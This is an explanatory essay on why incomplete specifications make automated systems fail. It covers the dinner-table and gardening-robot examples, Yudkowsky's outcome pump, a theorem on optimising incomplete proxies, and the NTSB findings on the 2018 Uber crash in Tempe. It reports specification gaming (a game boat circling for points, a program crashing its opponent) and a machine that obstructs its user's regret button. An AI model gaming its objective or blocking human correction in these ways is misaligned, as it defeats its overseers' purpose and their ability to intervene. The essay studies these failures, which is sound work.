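# Specifying complex tasks for automated systems, and what goes wrong when instructions are incomplete

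## What a specification is and how an instruction can fall short of one

To give a machine a task, someone has to say, show or check what a correct result is. Engineers call such a statement a specification. Some tasks have a short, exact specification, but most of the work people do doesn't, because people leave out much of what makes a result correct and rely on each other to supply it. A machine can then follow its instructions fully and still produce a result that looks plausible but is wrong. Programmers have faced this problem in ordinary software for decades, and engineers now face it in driverless cars, surgical robots and AI systems that write code.

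Suppose that a host, after dinner, asks a guest to clear the table. The guest will take the request to include at least these requirements, none of which the host mentioned:

- Carry the dishes without breaking them.
- Leave the plate of anyone who is still eating.
- Keep the food that is worth keeping and throw away the scraps.
- Leave the vase where it is.
- Do not throw away the letter that somebody put down beside the bread.
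- Do it now, and not tomorrow morning.

The list could go on. The host could not have listed everything on it beforehand, and would probably have thought of the letter only after finding it in the bin.

A specification, in the broad sense, is a statement of which behaviours or results count as acceptable. It can consist of words, rules, formulas, examples, tests or a reward, which is a number that a learning system receives for what it does and is trained to increase. The intended task is what the person giving the instruction wants, including any requirements they did not state. A check is any procedure for deciding whether a result is correct, such as a test suite, a measurement or the host's glance around the dining room. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they want, such as the number of objects still on the table instead of how well the table was cleared.

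### Permitted results and acceptable results

In *Stuttering Steps*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport compares one run of a system to a video whose frames are the system's states. A specification describes the set of all videos that show correct behaviour.

For the dinner table, imagine every film that a camera above it could record in the next half hour. Let *S* be the set of films the instruction permits and *A* the set the host would accept. The instruction is under-specified if *S* contains a film outside *A*, and too strict if *A* contains a film outside *S*. On a literal reading, "clear the table" requires only that the table end up bare, which makes it both under-specified and too strict. *S* includes a film in which the guest tips plates, food and letter into a bin bag, which would appall the host. It excludes a film in which the guest washes up but leaves the vase standing,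 which the host would be happy with.

Adding requirements can fix a specification that is too loose, but not one that is too strict. A specification with several requirements permits only the films that all of them permit, so a further requirement can shrink *S* but never enlarge it. If the host adds "carry every dish to the sink and wash it by hand", the guest can no longer tip everything straight into the bag, but also can't use the dishwasher, which the host would not have minded. To make the specification less strict, someone has to loosen a rule or write an exception into it.

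Adding rules can leave *S* empty. If the vase is on the table one evening, no film satisfies both "leave the table bare" and "never move the vase." On other evenings the rules are compatible, so their author could use both for years before noticing the conflict.

Programmers often make specifications too strict by describing steps when they could have described a result. MIT's course notes *6.005 — Software Construction* give the example of a routine that finds a value in an array (a numbered list). If the specification says that the routine goes down the array until it finds the value, a reader will infer that it starts at the low end and returns the first match, though the author may have meant that any match would do. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer (1985) listed this fault among "seven sins" of people who write specifications. He called it overspecification, which means describing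 a feature of one possible solution rather than of the problem.

For a few tasks, *S* and *A* are very close. A program sorts a list correctly if its output is in ascending order and contains exactly the items of the input. Without the second condition, a program that returns an empty list would pass. A program that meets both conditions leaves the author little to object to, unless the author also cares how long it takes.

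### Why people leave requirements out

Much of what the host left unsaid was knowledge the guest shared. Both have eaten many meals with other people, and asking the guest not to throw away the cutlery would seem rude or strange. Leaving such things out saves time, and it rarely does harm between people with similar lives. The host could write down most of these requirements if asked the right questions.

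Tacit skill is harder to deal with, because the person who has it cannot explain it even when asked. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In the earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gave the example of cyclists, who know how to keep their balance but may have no idea, or a mistaken one, of how they do it. Recognising a face is similar. We can pick out a person we know at a glance, though any description we give would usually fit millions of people. British police at the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but Polanyi noted that they used the resulting picture as only one clue among others. He also included medical diagnosis, since students can learn symptoms from a textbook but learn to apply that knowledge at the bedside, under a teacher.

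Polanyi argued that people can teach these skills without being able to describe them fully, because a teacher's instructions succeed only through the pupil's own intelligent effort. The pupil has to fill a gap in what the teacher said, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not have told him. So an instruction that works on a human pupil may still be incomplete, and its success is no evidence that it would work on a learner that brings less to it, or something different.

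When a task depends on tacit knowledge, examples can sometimes specify what a description cannot. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief on specification for policymakers, describes an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for one. People watched pairs of short videos and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and after hundreds of these judgements the robot could do it. The brief warns that such methods carry no guarantee. Like a sentence, a set of examples can be under-specified, because it leaves open what to do in cases that resemble none of them.

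Other requirements are missing because nobody foresaw the situation in which they would matter. Rudner and Toner count this among the main obstacles to a good specification, especially for systems that operate at a scale outside human experience. Questioning the specification's author beforehand may not help, because the author has no view, even a tacit one, about a case they have never thought of.

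### Two early statements of the problem

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) began with programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried that a machine may act faster than its owner can understand what it is doing, so the owner may not learn in time that it should be switched off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really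 wants, the machine may sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's "outcome pump", a wish-granting machine from the literature on AI alignment, is a similar modern example.) Wiener expected unsatisfactory results whenever two agencies foreign to each other cooperate and one has told the other its purpose incompletely. If people also cannot effectively interfere with the machine once they have started it, he wrote, they must be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Quotations often omit this condition about interference. Where somebody can watch and intervene in time, a badly stated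 purpose may only need to be corrected.

In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay first published in 1986, the software engineer Fred Brooks (1987) separated the difficulties inherent in software from those that only accompany its production, such as clumsy programming languages. Better tools remove the second kind, but they leave what Brooks called the hardest single part of building a software system, "deciding precisely what to build".

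Brooks argued that clients do not know what they want and usually do not know which questions need an answer. Even a request to make the new system work like the old paper one is wrong, in his view, because nobody ever wants exactly that. He also claimed that no client, even with an engineer's help, can state the requirements of a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some version of it. In the film example, the person whose preferences define *A* knows only part of it, and discovers some of the rest only by seeing a film and disliking it. Brooks therefore recommended prototypes, rough working versions that the client can try and criticize.

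Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Brooks also pointed out that even a flawless proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, so a verified program can still do the wrong thing if the specification permits it.

### What a machine does with the gap

A guest who is unsure about the letter holds it up and asks whose it is. This is a clarifying question, which brings out a missing requirement before or during a task. If the host is out of the room, the guest puts the letter on the sideboard, a guess that few hosts would object to. Human workers fill gaps in their instructions this way all day, mostly without noticing, so incomplete instructions can pass for complete until automation removes the workers.

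A machine also has to fill gaps in an instruction, but its design or training determines how. A conventional program takes the branch that its programmer wrote for all remaining cases. A system that learns by maximising a reward does whatever scored well in training. A language model trained on human writing has absorbed much of the background knowledge that people share and will often guess as a person would, which makes its wrong guesses harder to spot. Whether a system ever stops to ask also depends on how it was built.

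Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification in machine learning, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does. The design specification is nearly always a proxy for the ideal one, because the usual learning methods require the designer to write the goal as a quantity to maximise or minimise.

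A proxy of this kind can lead to specification gaming, meeting the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. In one of the cases that Rudner and Toner collect, a boat in a racing video game learned to circle in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because circling earned more points than finishing the race. In another, a program for playing tic-tac-toe evolved moves that won by crashing the opponent's software. The specifications permitted both behaviours. A person would probably not have thought of them, but a process that tries huge numbers of behaviours and keeps those with the best scores is good at finding ones that score well without serving the purpose.

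A bad proxy can produce bad results even when the system doesn't exploit a loophole. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. Rudner and Toner report that the tool learned to rate résumés lower if they contained words such as "women's", and that the engineers took several months to find out. The tool favoured applicants who resembled past hires, as it had been trained to do, but the designers had wanted it to favour strong applicants.

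Animals and people also game instructions. A captive dolphin in Mississippi, which earned fish by bringing litter to its handler, hid its litter and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. Employees sit through compulsory training sessions without paying attention. The contrast between the helpful guest and the literal machine holds for people who want the task to go well, but incentives can lead a person to act much like the machine.

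### Telling the failures apart

When an automated system does something its owner rejects, any of four things may have gone wrong, and a bad specification is often not the cause. A robot that clears tables can illustrate all four.

| Diagnosis | At the dinner table | Fault of the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement was missing | Nobody told the robot to keep leftovers, and it threw out half a roast | Yes |
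| Two requirements conflicted | The host wanted the table bare and also wanted the vase to stay on it | Yes |
| The requirement was present, but the system misread the situation | The robot had orders to keep leftovers and classified the roast as scraps | No |
| The requirement was present and understood, but the system did not follow it | The robot had the same orders, classified the roast as a leftover, and threw it out | No |

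An investigator can first ask whether any requirement in force ruled out what the system did. If none did, the requirement was missing. If one did, the next question is whether the system could have obeyed it without breaking another. If it couldn't, the requirements conflicted. If it could, the investigator can check what the system registered about the situation, and only if the system had the facts right does disobedience remain as the explanation. Saying that the system "understood" means that its records, or its behaviour on other occasions, show that it had both the requirement and the facts available in correct form. The word makes no claim here about a machine's inner life.

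Software engineers have long recognized the problems in the first two rows. Meyer listed them as silence, where no part of the text covers some feature of the problem, and contradiction, where two parts define a feature incompatibly. He listed ambiguity separately, for text that allows two readings. In the set picture, an ambiguous instruction permits the results of both readings, so it counts as missing the requirement that would have settled which reading applies. Specification gaming usually belongs in the first row too, since the specification permitted the result. If the instructions expressly forbade the loophole and the system used it anyway, the case belongs in the last row.

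The distinction matters because each fault needs a different repair. A new rule about leftovers helps the robot in the first row, but not the robot that mistakes a roast for scraps, which needs a better camera or better training in recognising food. Nor does it help the robot that already had the rule and ignored it. Rudner and Toner, writing about policy, also caution that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, either because of a failure unrelated to specification or because its designer meant harm or did not care.

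Real cases can fall under more than one heading. A robot may misclassify the roast because its designers gave it only two categories, crockery and rubbish, so the perception error comes from an omission in the design. The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is hard to classify for the same reason. To classify such a case, an investigator needs both the requirements in force at the time and a record of what the system detected from moment to moment.

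## Omitted goals: Yudkowsky's wish-granting machine and a theorem

The magic in Wiener's folk tales grants a wish exactly as worded. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that a wish is safe to make only if it includes nearly everything a person cares about. He made this argument through a story, which can't establish how often incomplete wishes go wrong. A later theorem gives exact conditions under which leaving something out of a goal does harm, which also helps identify the cases where it doesn't.

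### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's machine, the outcome pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind, and the user controls it with a function rather than instructions in English. The function gives each possible outcome a probability of reset, and outcomes with a low reset probability become more likely. If the user tosses a fair coin and sets the reset probability to 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

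In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The user holds up a photograph of her so that the pump's scanners can identify her, and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body high into the air, away from the building. The pump also has a regret button. Whatever function the user has set, the pump is almost certain to reset any future in which they press the button, but a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach it.

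If the user adds a condition against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky then imagines a longer wish, which also forbids the walls to crumble (a building without walls has no boundary to be inside) and forbids waiting until the fire is out and a rescue worker removes the body. Even this wish permits a rescue that badly burns or terrifies her. He also raises choices that the user may never have thought about, such as whether to trade the life of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer, for hers. In the terms of the dinner-table example, each condition removes from the permitted set *S* only a bad outcome that somebody thought of.

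### The argument in premises

The argument behind the story runs roughly as follows.

1. The machine ranks outcomes by the stated wish alone, and it can reach outcomes that the user would never consider.
2. What the user wants depends on a great many things, and no short description captures them.
3. The user can't tell in advance which of these things the machine's route to the goal will affect.
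4. Therefore any wish much shorter than a full account of the user's values leaves open some outcome that scores well and that the user would hate, and the machine will find it.

In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How much trouble premise 1 causes depends on how strongly the pump optimises, because the disaster needs strong optimisation as well as an incomplete wish. An outcome's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the pump does not reset after it. Suppose that firefighters would have had one chance in ten of bringing the mother out alive, and that an explosion had one chance in a million of throwing her out. If the pump resets only when she is still inside, neither outcome triggers a reset, and the rescue remains 100,000 times likelier than the explosion. The explosion becomes the likelier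 outcome only if its greater distance raises the chance of no reset by a factor of more than 100,000. A function that keeps rewarding distance may do that, but a milder wish might have worked. The window is a harder case, because people do jump from burning buildings.

The odd questions about dogs and murderers make premise 2 plausible. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description of a person's judgements exists, because a brain is finite. In a 2024 reply to critics, he estimated that this description would take between a hundred and a billion bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and used 13,333 as a stand-in. But a wish doesn't have to spell out someone's values if it can point to something that already contains them, such as the user's own judgement. The regret button is such a pointer, but it fails in the story because the pump can act on the user as well as on the fire.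 A wish that relies on human approval therefore also has to rule out the wrong ways of getting that approval.

Premise 3 resembles Brooks's claim that clients discover their requirements by trying a version of the product. The premise is most convincing for large, unfamiliar tasks. When people have done a job thousands of times, past accidents have already revealed many of the missing requirements.

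The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A few failed patches don't show that every patch will fail. The machine also won't necessarily select a bad outcome just because *S* contains one. The dinner guest, for example, works from a very loose instruction and does no harm. The argument needs a reason to expect bad outcomes to score *better* than good ones.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has given such a reason informally. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Nate Soares quoted the remark in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. This can happen because the variables compete for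 resources, so an optimiser gains by taking resources from whatever the objective ignores.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition with one human and one robot. The state of the world is described by *L* attributes, and the human's utility *U* rises with each of them. A constraint function *C* also rises with each attribute, and a state is feasible only if *C* is at most zero, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a proxy for *U* that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, eventually bringing the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or raising it without limit if it has no upper bound.

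A gardening robot has ten hours a week. It spends *x* hours on the lawn and *y* on the vegetables, with *x* + *y* at most 10. The owner's true utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before, but the owner has told the robot only to maximise *x*. The robot starts with *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, leaving three hours unused.

| Hours on lawn and vegetables | Proxy (*x*) | True utility (ln *x* + ln *y*) |
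|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 2 | 2.30 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.22 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 2.77 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 2.20 |

The robot first spends the idle hours on the lawn, and the owner gains. After that, it can spend more time on the lawn only by taking time from the vegetables, where the owner values it more. Once the vegetables get less than about 1.13 hours, the owner is worse off than at the start, but the proxy gives the robot no reason to stop. At (9.99, 0.01) the utility is −2.30, and it falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

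Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle at some final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

An attribute's floor may be tolerable, so the main theorem needs two conditions. First, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact (here, closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Then, for any level *u*, fully optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy reduces the human's utility to *u* or below. How low the floor must be depends on *u*, so the theorem doesn't imply unlimited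 harm if every floor is high.

The proof extends the argument about the final state. Take all the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Because they form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on one that the proxy counts. If the floor allows this, the new state is feasible and scores higher than anything in the set, so it must lie outside the set. A robot that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum has therefore left behind every state with utility of at least *u*. In the garden, among all the states at least as good as the starting point, the one with the most lawn work has about 8.87 hours of it, and the robot goes on towards 10. (Strictly, the garden fits the model if one takes ln *x* and ln *y* as the attributes, which puts the floor for zero hours at minus infinity.)

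The guarantee also depends on compactness. Without it, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can increase as far as possible while utility keeps returning to a fixed level. Compactness holds, for example, when utility and cost are each sums over separate attributes, increasing any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and returns diminish so that the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

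Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Utility is the sum of four things the designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Utility also ends below that level if the proxy contains any other pair of attributes. If none of the four can go below zero, the best allocation gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing the proxy gives revenue and engagement about 7.07 each and the other two zero, for a total of about 14.1. These numbers are invented.

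### Where the result fails

While resources are idle, even a badly incomplete proxy can help, which makes early trials misleading. An owner who watched the robot only between (2, 5) and (5, 5) would have seen the lawn and the garden as a whole improve together and might have concluded that lawn hours were a good measure of both.

High floors limit the damage. If a rule guarantees the vegetables two hours, the robot stops at (8, 2), where the owner is better off than at the start. If the rule guarantees them one hour, the owner loses only a little. Laws, physical limits and other people's objections similarly protect many things that nobody mentions to the machine.

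A robot can sometimes improve one attribute without giving up any of another. If one round of watering serves both the lawn and the vegetables, a robot that waters to help the lawn also helps the vegetables. The model excludes such cases by assuming that the robot can always give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

The theorem also requires a proxy that keeps rising. The instruction "Spend five hours on the lawn, then stop" would leave the garden at (5, 5), the best allocation. But a goal that looks bounded may not be. Soares's talk used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water adds no points. If the broom maximises its *expected* score and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still raise that expected score by fetching more water in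 case of a leak, so a bounded task helps only if the machine accepts a result that is good enough.

The theorem concerns a fixed proxy, but people can often revise one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the human replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might wreck something unmentioned for a tiny gain between two inspections, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They get a better result if they assume that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. The human can then name whichever attributes would currently benefit most from more resources. At the start, extra time adds utility at a rate of 1/2 per hour on the lawn and 1/5 on the vegetables, so the lawn is the right goal. At (5, 5) both rates are 1/5, and the owner should switch the robot off. Wiener's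 warning applied when people cannot interfere, and the model supports that condition. Revision also works only if the robot doesn't obstruct it, as the pump obstructed the use of the regret button.

Another remedy in the same paper is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then a real gain. In the model, combining this restraint with regular revision leads to the best feasible state. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

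*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) returns to Yudkowsky's question of how much information a safe wish must contain. It studies fixed objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the machine brings them about, and measures how many bits of information about the designer's preferences such an objective carries. A message of *k* bits can't convey more than *k* bits of information, whether it consists of code or of thousands of human choices between examples.

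Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, which has no information about the world or its designer, will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen goal could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance of these two. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires either an impractically large amount of information or a limit on the machine's capabilities, and the right limit also yields valuable results. This fits the calculation for the outcome pump, where a mild push left the rescue much more likely than the explosion. They claim that their results cover any objective that present industrial methods produce. However, their agent has an accurate model of its environment and maximises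 its objective exactly, and the results don't show how closely a trained system resembles it.

### Uncertain goals and incomplete contracts

Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about their objective and treat what people say and do as evidence about it. Suppose the gardening robot could dig up the vegetable bed to sow more grass. It assigns a 70% probability to the owner valuing this at +10 and a 30% probability to the owner valuing it at −20. Digging therefore has an expected value of +1, compared with 0 for leaving the bed alone. If the robot asks first and the owner answers correctly, it digs only in the good case, for an expected value of 7. Asking thus adds 6 to the expected value, and is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. A robot that was certain of its goal would gain nothing by asking.

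However, a robot that has never considered that the owner might care about vegetables has no reason to ask about them either. Uncertainty can't make up for a missing requirement that isn't among the possibilities the robot considers.

Inverse reward design applies the same idea to a reward that somebody has already written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, define the problem as inferring the true reward from a proxy, the training environment for which the designer intended it, and a set of possible rewards. The machine treats the designer's choice of proxy for that environment as evidence of what they wanted. In Bayesian terms, a possible true reward becomes more probable if the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment would score well under it.

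If the owner wrote "maximise lawn hours" while testing the robot in a garden without vegetables, the instruction is good evidence about lawns but almost none about vegetables, because the owner could have written it whether they loved vegetables, hated them or didn't care. When the robot later comes across a vegetable bed, it can detect that its instructions don't cover vegetables and avoid a drastic choice. The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out, that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good results in the training environment. If the owner never tested the robot, or the proxy already worked badly in the test garden, the inference starts from a false premise. The method also requires the correct reward to be among those it considers.

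Contracts between people have a similar gap, familiar to lawyers and economists. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that contracts usually, and perhaps inevitably, fail to specify what to do in every contingency, because drafting takes time and thought, people make mistakes, and some promises are hard to enforce. People trade anyway because courts and custom help fill the gaps. If a hired gardener digs up the vegetables to get more lawn, the owner can sue, and a court can read into the contract a duty of reasonable care that neither side wrote down. Custom can prevent the damage without the expense of a lawsuit, since most gardeners would leave the vegetables alone because they know what people in their trade don't do.

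No court supplies the terms missing from a reward function. Unless the designer has provided another way to fill them in, the machine optimises the function as written. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can reproduce how people think when they connect an incomplete contract to the institutions and norms around it. That would help most where the norms are settled, because the machine would have little to consult in a situation that no court or custom has dealt with.

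### The dispute over language models

Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about what gardeners and rescuers do and don't do, and some readers think this weakens the case built on Yudkowsky's essay. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI had portrayed it, namely producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when they literally asked for something else. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate measure of human values. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to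 understand them.

In reply to this line of criticism, Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human preferences very well. He said the essay was about how much information has to get into a machine's preferences, and that a machine can know the same information without acting on it. That was why he used an outcome pump as his example rather than an AI that misunderstands people. He added that the essay didn't claim it would be hard to put the information there, and that it left open the possibility of people typing in the 13,333 answers by hand.

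The theorem supports his distinction. Even if the gardening robot could answer every question about how much its owner loves vegetables, it would still maximise *x* by spending every hour on the lawn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on what the proxy measures, regardless of what else the robot knows.

But this doesn't refute Barnett's point, because a designer could use that knowledge to build a better proxy. A sceptic in the discussion of his essay answered that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what was good, and that this would bring nobody closer to solving alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger lacks context and answers too slowly to consult about every decision, while a model inside the system has neither problem. Even so, the model's rating of an outcome is itself a proxy, and a strong optimiser can find outcomes that the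 model wrongly rates as good.

A year later Barnett restated his claim in terms of behaviour. He wrote that around 2015 many people who theorised about AI safety imagined a system that would receive a slightly wrong goal and pursue it rigidly to an extreme. Language models, he said, typically don't do this and usually do what the user meant. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but thought it was an open question whether powerful systems would do so robustly, in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if, for instance, developers could make models that resist attempts to talk them out of their rules without extra input and output filters.

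Marklund and colleagues distinguish training a model to imitate people from training it on results alone, which helps explain why both sides can point to evidence. Imitation training scores the model's actions directly, and a model that proposes what a human rescuer would propose will rarely suggest blowing up the building. Training on results alone rewards any method that works, including methods no rescuer would use, so good behaviour under imitation training is weak evidence of how a model trained on results would behave. *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*, a forum post from 2025, suggested what better evidence would look like. Its author thought that language models could already explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without proposing anything bizarre, but pointed out that no robot could yet carry out the rescue as safely as a human firefighter.

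## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the rules the software followed and a record of what it detected in its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

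The car was inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intended it to work. Uber let the software drive on routes the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

### How the software predicted movement

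The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software then went through four steps.

1. It put each object into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other.
2. It used the class to assign the object a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of driving along that lane.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict where the object would go.
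4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, it changed its plan or began to avoid the hazard.

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it predicted that they would stay still and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

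Under these rules, the system treated a person whose classification kept changing as a series of different objects, none of which had been moving sideways. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, pointed out that the design did not allow for a rule that "whatever we think it is", the object is moving and the car is going to hit it.

### From detection to emergency

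Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the car was in the right-hand lane. The software first detected her when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
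| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right, the side she was walking towards. That would have worked for a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds the plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

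The system never classed her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, but by its own description of the design, a crosswalk affected the goal the system assigned to an object, not the object's class. Where she crossed therefore explains the wrong predictions better than the wrong classes. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), which treats the crash as a badly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed of decision, says that different sensors gave conflicting information. In the NTSB's timeline, however, radar supplied only the first class and lidar supplied all the later ones, so most of the changes in class occurred within the lidar output.

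Better prediction would have made hard braking unnecessary. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

### The one-second pause

Uber's software limited automatic braking in two ways. It would not slow the car at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity), and it would not increase the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second (5 m/s³). Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit.

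In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if it could prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

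Together, these rules kept the car from braking hard in an emergency unless the obstacle moved or another path opened up. An emergency already required more braking than the software would apply, and the car got closer to the obstacle during the pause.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because of false alarms, in which the software might make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that wasn't there. Ladkin thought this a sound technical reason, because a car that brakes where no human driver would is likely to be hit from behind. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not say that needless braking was the cause.

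Business Insider reported another possible motive. Current and former employees alleged that managers wanted to give Uber's new chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride. According to 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on that report, the target was at most one incident per demonstration, such as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there. If so, smoothness had become a proxy for progress, and a car could score better on it by ignoring hazards, though the NTSB made no such finding.

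An idealised calculation shows roughly how the pause affected the speed of impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, a speed at which it would have covered about 23 metres in the time left. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed *v* on reaching the pedestrian would have been given by *v*² = 19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23, which makes *v* 6.8 metres per second, or about 15 mph. If the braking had built up from zero at the permitted 5 m/s³, the car would have taken about 1.3 seconds to cover the distance and slowed by only 4.2 metres per second, hitting her at about 34 mph. The recorded impact speed was 39 mph. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes, the car's gentle slowing for a turn ahead, and the extra time she would have had to get clear.

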